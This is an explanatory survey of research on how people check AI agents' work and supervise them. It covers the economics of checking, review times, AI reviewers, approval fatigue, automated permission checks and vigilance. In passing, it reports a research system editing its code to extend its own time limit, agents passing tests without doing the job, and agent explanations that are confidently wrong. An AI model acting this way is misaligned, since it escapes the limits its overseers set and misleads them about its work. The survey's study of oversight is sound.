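This result depends on the AI being worse than the person. Once the AI is right, say, 90% of the time, even unchecked delegation beats manual work for both the worker and her employer, and they disagree only about how much she should check. The good checker with *k* = 1 and a manual cost of 2.5 would cut her checking effort from 0.68 to 0.13, giving a success rate of about 92%. Her employer would want full effort, which would raise the rate to 95%. I think this case is the more relevant one for a growing share of office work, given how quickly agents have improved.

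### What the model leaves out

The abrupt switches come partly from simplifying assumptions. Huang and colleagues show that when fitting AI into only part of a job is awkward, some workers delegate part of the work, and the switch becomes smoother. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries. The employer still loses under both changes. The main example uses numbers chosen to make these effects visible, so the sizes in the table are not estimates for any real workplace.

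The model covers a single task and, like Aghion and Tirole's, leaves out any loss of checking skill over time. The worker in the model also never rejects a correct answer by mistake, but real reviewers sometimes do.

Some of the ways an employer can encourage checking appear weak in the model. A small reward of 0.2 per unit of visible checking effort gets the weak checker in the table to start, but only at an effort of about 0.08, which catches 2% of errors. Raising his own stake in the outcome from 14 to just over 16 brings him to the point of starting. Training him to check better does more. Huang and colleagues find that when better checking and faster manual work cost the same to acquire, improving checking is usually the cheaper way to bring a worker up to the employer's standard.

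Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies of people who accept wrong AI output, in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. Most of this research concerns single suggestions, and researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to checking an agent that edits several files and runs commands before it proposes a change.

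Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data from an experiment in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They examine one clinician in detail, counting a case as correct only if all 14 possible findings matched the expert diagnosis. Across 38 cases, the clinician was right in 44.7% when working alone and 39.5% when working with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, and that working alone was the better choice.

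The theory deserves much stronger evidence than this exercise provides. The gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is one X-ray out of 38, so the estimate of checking ability depends on a single case. The clinician's average recorded time was also longer with the AI than without it. It becomes a saving of about a third only after Huang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the time spent reading and filling in the interface. The experiment also assigned clinicians to use the AI or not, so it can't show whether people switch abruptly when they choose for themselves. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test.

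### The break-even error rate

The utilities in this model are hard to estimate for a real job. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses minutes instead, which makes the trade-off easier to apply. Suppose an agent drafts the monthly financial report for the analyst who prepares it. If the draft contains an error, she takes five minutes on average to find it and ten minutes to fix it. An error that reaches the directors takes ten hours to sort out.

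Each minute of checking has a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves 600 − 10 = 590 minutes. She should keep checking as long as the chance that an error remains is more than 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the agent's drafts are wrong less often than that, she shouldn't check them at all. If 20% of drafts are wrong, she should check each one for about 16 minutes, and if 2% are wrong, for about 4.

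In both cases she stops at the same remaining risk, 0.85%. So a better agent saves her time but doesn't make the finished reports more accurate until it is good enough that she stops checking. A faster way to find errors, or higher stakes, does make them more accurate. The exact result depends on errors turning up at a steady rate during the search. Lijo finds that it fails under other search patterns, but in all of them, trusting the agent too much never leads workers to check more or let fewer errors through.

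Trusting the agent too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the analyst thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it does, she saves about 12 minutes per report but loses 33 once she counts the errors that get through. If she thinks it errs ten times as often as it does, she loses about 7 minutes.

She also has to find out the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, she would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. At one report a month, that would take 29 years, and she would presumably be using a different agent by then. Teams that produce thousands of similar documents can collect this evidence quickly, but someone who delegates a few large and varied jobs can't.

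Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some training in prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, the 11.5 minutes saved are worth the lost accuracy only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much or seen little at stake in an experiment, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

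### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens across a whole economy when doing work gets cheaper faster than checking it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) They give each task two costs. The cost to automate it is

complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge),

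and the cost to verify the result is

expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience.

The cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking its work depends on people. Experts need years to build their experience, and mistakes in some kinds of work take years to show up.

A firm uses an agent when the cost to automate is below a person's wage. It can afford to check the agent when the cost to verify is below a budget *B*, the most it would pay to be sure of the result. This gives four kinds of task:

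| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

An agent can reconcile two accounts or write a five-year sales forecast for about the same price. A mismatch in the accounts shows up immediately, so reconciliation probably falls in the safe zone. The firm won't know for years whether the forecast was accurate, so forecasting probably falls in the runaway risk zone, where a firm has a strong incentive to use the agent but no affordable way to check its work.

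The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose agents can cheaply do 70 out of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, so the gap is 20. If only 40 of those 50 are tasks that agents do, 30 agent tasks go unchecked, and the gap understates the problem. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the number of unchecked agent tasks, 30 in this example, as what drives the risk.

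They expect the gap to widen for two reasons besides cheaper computing. Automating routine work removes the practice that turns juniors into experts, which they call the "missing junior loop". Experts who check agents also leave behind corrections and notes that developers can use as training data, which makes more tasks automatable. Using more experienced checkers may not lower the cost, because pay can rise faster than speed. If an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much and checks four times as fast, each check costs twice as much.

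A firm that skips checks keeps the savings, while customers and others bear part of the damage, so firms check too little. The firm is in the same position as the worker in Huang and colleagues' model, whose interests conflict with the employer's. Catalini and colleagues' main remedy is to make firms liable for the harm, which raises the budget *B*.

Their paper is theoretical and estimates none of these quantities. Its formula for the cost of verification multiplies an expert's wage by the time until the outcome is known, which treats checking as waiting. But a senior analyst can spot a silly growth assumption in a sales forecast in five minutes. The authors reply that the firm is liable until the outcome is known, so waiting has a cost even when nobody is checking. That is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, but it makes "verification" mean something much broader than reading an agent's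 work.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, makes a stronger claim than the paper's model supports. According to the release, the time a person needs to check work "is fixed by biology", but in the model, better tools can lower the cost of verification by showing experts sooner what went wrong. The gap can therefore close if that cost falls fast enough.

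### How long checking takes

The most useful measurements come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of AI models on professional tasks. As Lijo restates them, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's work 39% of the time.

If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the 61% that aren't usable, the average task takes 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If every draft is usable, it takes 113.5 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast. As long as someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, even an AI that produced drafts instantly and never made a mistake would make the work only 3.7 times as fast. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a newer one whose drafts were usable 80% of the time would bring the average to 194 minutes, or about twice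 as fast. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

GDPval uses the 109 minutes its graders spent as a stand-in for review time. Review might take less time for someone who set the task and knows the client, and more for someone who has to sign the result.

Evidence from actual work is patchier. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Lijo found that they spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing their work after a colleague's review with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could easily be chance. METR's follow-up in late 2025 found that nine returning developers had become faster with AI, by 18% or 25% depending on the method, so the slowdown in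 the first trial is a poor guide to newer tools. A 2025 trial in Lijo's survey found that doctors with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored better on clinical reasoning, which suggests that the extra time is sometimes worthwhile.

Code review already took substantial time before agents. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) cites a figure from Google, where a programmer spends about an hour on average answering reviewers and revising between sending a change for review and submitting it. Bhati also describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which estimated that autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. Bhati infers that the bottleneck has moved to review, testing and release. That is plausible, but releases could also have grown less because users didn't want new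 versions that often.

How much of an agent's output needs reading depends on what the agent supplies with it. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, estimates that reviewers must read 100% of the output of a tool that gives no indication of its confidence, because they have no basis for skipping anything. If the tool cites its sources and states its confidence, the share falls to 49%. The error rate stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations, so reading less is fairly safe but not guaranteed to be. The study also warns that estimates made when the location of the errors is already known understate the required reading by a factor of about 2.7.

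People can check an agent's work faster without checking it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions made by an agent operating a computer. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When AI can do the checking

The obvious objection to the measurability gap is that AI can reduce the effort of checking as well. Catalini and colleagues accept this for work where checking is much easier than doing, such as mathematical proofs. A computer program can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to understand how the AI found it. A person still has to read the theorem statement and decide whether it is the one she wanted, but the statement is usually short compared with the proof.

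Checks of this kind also save time for everyone who later uses the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If twenty managers each spend half an hour tracing the figures in a report, they spend ten hours in total, whereas the agent might link every figure to its source in a few seconds.

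Software tests work in a similar way but are less reliable, because someone has to write them and they can check the wrong things. Bhati cites a system at Meta that writes tests with AI and then filters them. Of the generated tests, 75% built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended, so the filtering made it useful. Without such a filter, the number of tests is little evidence that the work is correct. In another study, agents that solved a programming problem wrote tests about as often as agents that failed. Agents can also pass a test without doing the job, which researchers saw in 13.8% of attempts at a set of very long programming tasks.

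Most office work has no proof checker or test suite, so the candidate for checking an agent's work is another AI that reviews it. This is cheap. In an experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an attempt with one round of review by one AI critic cost 47 cents in total, including the agent's own work and revisions, and 62.7% of attempts were correct.

Catalini and colleagues think AI review gives false confidence, because the reviewer and the agent have similar training and miss the same things. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its reports, and a reviewer misses 20% of ordinary mistakes. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 2% of reports go out wrong. If the reviewer can't see half of the agent's mistakes at all and misses 20% of the rest, 6% do. The firm would see the same review process and the same approvals in both cases. The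 disagreement therefore depends on how often AI models share blind spots, and Catalini and colleagues assume they often do but don't measure it.

Lijo tested an AI reviewer directly and found a different weakness. One Claude model drafted short briefs with figures from companies' financial filings, and a second, more capable one checked them against the filings. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some drafts. When the reviewer was correctly told that 30% of drafts contained an error, it checked them and no wrong figure got through. When its instructions put the error rate at 3%, it made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. But whenever it looked at a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

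This counts in favour of AI reviewers, at least where the answer is in a document, because the reviewer could find the errors and failed only because it had been told there was little to find. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and Lijo couldn't compare the two because the drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. *The Checking Problem* gives a less encouraging result for tools that check their own work. Self-checking cut the share that people had to read from 49% to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and was the only setup that exceeded the error limit.

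A firm with a good AI reviewer still needs someone to estimate how often the agent is wrong, or the reviewer may do what Lijo's did. Estimating the error rate takes far less work than reading everything. Lijo's 140 clean briefs were enough to show that the rate was probably below 2.1%, and at the prices in the experiment reviewing stopped being worthwhile below 4.5%. Human checking time then grows with the number of kinds of work an agent does and how often the agent changes, rather than with the number of briefs. For high-volume, repetitive work with clear right answers, this considerably weakens Catalini and colleagues' argument.

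Automatic checks reduce the need for human work much less when a task is one-off and depends on what somebody wants. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates the cost of checking a result from the cost of specifying it, and argues that automatic checks reduce only the first. If 10% of a project consists of decisions that nobody has made before, a person has to make those decisions, however good the tests are. In the monthly report, an AI reviewer can confirm that the legal settlement matches the ledger to the cent, but the analyst still has to decide whether the directors should see it as a one-off.

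## How people supervise agents in practice

An analyst who wants to judge for herself how the directors see a legal settlement, rather than leave it to the agent writing her report, can say so in her instructions, catch the issue in the agent's plan, interrupt when the agent reaches it, refuse to release the report, or send a correction afterwards. Stepping in later usually takes more effort. Most of the evidence on how people use these options comes from software developers, who took up agents early. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. The developers supervised agents before, during and after the work, and put much of their effort into preparation before the agent started.

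Having a chance to step in is not enough. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab analyses in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

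- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls do.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret the agent's steps, assumptions and use of tools as well as its final output.
- Control: the user can direct and limit the agent, for instance by closing off certain files or requiring approval for certain actions.
- Intervention: the user can pause, redirect, undo or stop the work before a mistake spreads.

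Intervention depends on the other conditions, because someone who can't tell what an agent has done doesn't know when to pause it. Passi and Singh found that companies building agents put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what the agent did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, users of these agents have formal authority but lack much of the information they need for real authority.

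### Setting the task and the permissions

Before an agent starts, its supervisor can choose which folders and services it may reach, cap its running time, list the actions that need approval, and write standing instructions that it reads at the start of every job. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the file of standing instructions was "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings, and one used an agent that another team had set up. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what their agents could access.

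Deciding how much to specify in a prompt is hard. The biology team argued about this when it wrote test tasks. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. That wouldn't bother someone who just wants the analysis done, but writing the long prompt uses up time that delegation was supposed to save. In a small experiment by the team, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one.

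Knowing the subject helps a supervisor set the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at that task. Novices' sessions succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Being a programmer mattered less, with success rates of about 30% for people in software jobs and 26% for everyone else. However, the expertise ratings depend partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

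Users also tend to loosen an agent's permissions as they use it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as allowing anything run through Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

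Some limits fail because the agent can change them. In 2024, the software company Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific research and gave its experiments a time limit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Supervisors therefore have to put limits where the agent can't change them.

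People don't vary the limits they set on agents much by type of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Choudhuri and colleagues had found a strong personal leaning in what developers would accept, and Wu and colleagues' survey found one in what developers said they did. Wu and colleagues suggest that the software may encourage developers to keep the same limits across activities, because many agents set permissions for a whole session or project.

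### Approving the plan

Many agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. The supervisor sees the steps in ordinary language and can question them, reorder them or break the job into smaller ones. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues split work into pieces they could test separately. When the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the problem, one developer wrote the most important lines of code and left the rest to the agent.

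People examine plans much more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out an action. A plan is short and easy to read, and rejecting it wastes little work. Some users will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds when they saw their own idea written out, but they had evidently read it. Anthropic's study of expertise used an AI model to analyze sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

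A plan can look sensible but leave out a choice that matters. One developer described an example to Dhanorkar and colleagues in which an agent is told to go from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted one that also lets the user set the length of the stop. In the monthly report, a step called "classify unusual items" would look fine to the analyst, but she wouldn't know from it that a decision about the legal settlement was coming.

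The agent may also depart from a good plan. Several of the developers treated the approved plan as an accurate record of the work and judged the output by how good the plan had looked. One said of the agent's steps, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent followed the plan.

### Watching and interrupting

While an agent runs, the supervisor can usually see a scrolling log of the files it opens, the commands it runs and parts of its reasoning. She can pause it, add information, redirect it or stop it, but she can't read everything. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second; an adult reads about five.

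The developers in the 2025 interviews rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. A year later, 57% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the output and intervened when needed. The two groups aren't directly comparable, and self-reports may overstate how much developers watch. In the survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch mainly to see whether the agent is doing the right job.

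A good cue can save a supervisor a lot of reading. One of the biology team's tasks was to label whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looks at a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise while the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check is quick, but it requires knowing how flies walk.

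Ryo's plot doesn't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, it shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

Even a supervisor who notices a problem may find it hard to fix while the agent is running. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Another estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and said they always sounded confident.

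Agents sometimes stop to ask for input before a person interrupts them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions help a supervisor who isn't watching, but the agent decides which choices are worth raising.

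### Approving single actions

When an agent needs permission for an action, it shows the supervisor the command, and she can allow it, refuse it, or allow all commands of that kind from then on. She has to predict the command's effect before it runs, often while she is busy with something else, whereas she can go back to finished code and look at it again.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from facing many approval requests. The most common illustration is Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. Approving without reading can even be sensible, by the break-even logic that Lijo applied to drafts. If a dangerous command takes ten hours to clean up, and ten seconds of reading always exposes it, reading is worthwhile when one request in a thousand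 is dangerous but not when one in ten thousand is.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence because the company knew which command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

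Those testers were working in a practice environment with nothing to lose, so people probably do better on real projects. Some of the drop may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since they may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check called auto mode that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 17% is a poor catch rate even for people who have just started, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation, and many testers were presumably not reading the prompts from the beginning.

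In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Actions that used the internet or outside services got the least scrutiny, with 36% often approving them without close review. Even for reading passwords and other secrets, the share was 21%.

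Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who use agents a lot may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often each developer had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not review actions more closely or use more safeguards. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

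For many users, software now approves individual actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and in October it began extending this to most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each action and blocks the ones that look irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People then have a few important requests to review instead of hundreds of trivial ones, which should help, though the automated check let through 11% of the planted commands.

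### Better-targeted supervision or growing complacency

Before this change, experienced users had already often stopped approving actions one by one. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between user messages.

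Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, supervision has become better targeted. But the same numbers are compatible with growing complacency. A user who refuses a bad command at a prompt has no reason to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace corrections that users once made at the prompt. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user had enough to continue alone.

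The experienced group is also unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. They may have differed from the other users from the start.

The rate at which users interrupt an agent doesn't show how many of its mistakes they catch. Suppose two users each interrupt nine turns out of 100, and the agent makes mistakes in ten. The first user stops eight of the bad turns and one good one, while the second stops one bad turn and eight that were only slow. They interrupt equally often, but the first catches 80% of the mistakes and the second 10%. To tell such users apart, researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes, perhaps by planting some, and then follow the same people as they gain experience.

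Wu and colleagues suggest two hypotheses about why developers read approval requests less closely. One is that the developers who do so are those who watch the output and interrupt, which would suggest that they have shifted their attention to the output. The other is that developers read requests less closely as the number in a session grows, which would point to fatigue. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports the fatigue hypothesis, but it measured only how testers responded to the approval prompt, not whether they would have caught the problem by watching the output.

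Newer figures from Anthropic make it more likely that users are complacent about single actions. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Supervision as a whole looks better, because the same user population still rejects 39% of plans. The auto-approval rate will be less informative about users from now on, because the default changed in August and many users will never have chosen auto-approval.

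People also appear to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among individual actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers' agents, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The people who run complex tasks may also be more experienced, so lower involvement isn't necessarily neglect.

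### Auditing afterwards

Once the agent has finished, the supervisor has the result, usually along with a summary by the agent and perhaps a log. She can correct the work, run it again or undo the agent's actions if they are reversible. The developers who spoke with Dhanorkar and colleagues discussed checking the result more than any other form of supervision. Checking how the agent produced the result is much rarer. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

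A case from a biology lab shows what this can miss. Researchers filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and software estimated each fly's speed in every frame. They asked an agent to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate the averages for each fly and then average across the group, which accounts for differences between flies.

The agent produced a tidy file, and its final numbers fell within the margin the researchers had set for a correct answer, so they took it for a success. When they went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Passi and Singh quote the team's verdict that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

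The shortcut would probably have given a wrong answer with a different group of flies. An agent in an office could similarly fill in a branch's missing sales from one similar branch and get close to the right total this month by luck. The researchers caught the mistake because they knew how the calculation should go and had a record of how the agent did it. They also had time to check, since testing agents was their job.

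Most records of agents' work are hard to use. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart, producing a log of 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain its work is quicker than reading the log, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Reviewers therefore take shortcuts. Besides relying on the plan, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to agents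 that produce too much to read. That is fair, but the habits aren't equally safe. Tests check at least part of the result, while reviewers who trust the agent more in unfamiliar areas check least where they are least likely to notice a mistake. Tests can still miss problems, since a reviewer who relied on a test of the final numbers would have accepted the fly analysis.

Some developers still read everything when the stakes were high enough. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction also requires another review, because an agent may change other parts of the code while fixing a problem.

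### Supervising several agents at once

While an agent works alone for several minutes, its supervisor has nothing to do and can start another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several agents at once. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and three was the most common number. The most anyone had run on their own machine was eight, although one developer gave small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

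The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how much attention each agent needs. Suppose an agent works alone for eight minutes and then needs four minutes of checking and new instructions. Each agent takes up four of the supervisor's minutes in every twelve, so she can supervise three. If she also needs a minute to remember what each agent was doing, the number falls to 2.6. Agents that work alone for 40 minutes don't raise the limit of three if their output then takes 20 minutes to check. These figures are invented, but they show why longer runs don't by themselves let one person supervise more agents.

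The developers had trouble keeping track of their agents. One returned to a session and could neither remember nor find the agent's instructions. Others found that an agent had been idle, waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. Errors and requests for clarification most needed a quick response, but the developers missed them most consistently.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to help with this. It works out which tasks can run side by side, records each session, and shows on one screen which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. They tested the tool with 16 developers, most fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it.

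| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The increase in the number of agents suggests that part of the limit comes from poor displays rather than the supervisor's mental capacity. The developers also reported less effort in keeping track and less context switching, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. Nobody had to review or merge the code, which is the slowest part of the job, so three agents is a generous estimate of how many a person could supervise while checking their work properly. It also does not set an upper limit on how many agents a person could keep running, because there were only six tasks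 and some had to wait for others.

A much larger survey also points to three, though it counted AI tools rather than agents. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,488 US workers surveyed by the consulting firm BCG. Workers' ratings of their own productivity rose with the number of tools they used at once, peaked at three and fell beyond four, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Some of that fall may be due to the kinds of jobs held by people who use four or more tools.

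The survey also links supervision to strain. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'AI brain fry' is real* that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort at work, felt 12% more mental fatigue and had 19% more information overload. About 14% of those who used AI described what BCG calls "brain fry". Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, said people got a lot more done but felt there were "too many decisions to make".

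The strain of monitoring agents may affect what supervisors let through. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to report this (a correlation of 0.24). The survey can't show which came first, but supervisors with several agents waiting have an obvious reason to approve work quickly.

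## Why supervisors miss errors

Supervisors may approve bad work because several agents are waiting and they are in a hurry, but they also miss errors when they have enough time, only one agent to supervise and the intention to check. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this happens to operators of automated plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring a system that almost never fails. Taking over is also hard, because handling unusual faults takes more skill than normal operation and the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

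Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice doesn't solve. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster and from more information than a person can handle, the operator can't confirm that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Someone supervising an AI agent can usually do it, but slowly, by going through the work afterwards. Ong can't follow three minutes of analysis as it happens, but he could spend two hours repeating it.

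### Vigilance and rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive over a long period. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more signs of German submarines the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second, and observers had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports that a 30-minute break restored performance completely.

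Managers used to make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can probably tick a box just as inattentively.

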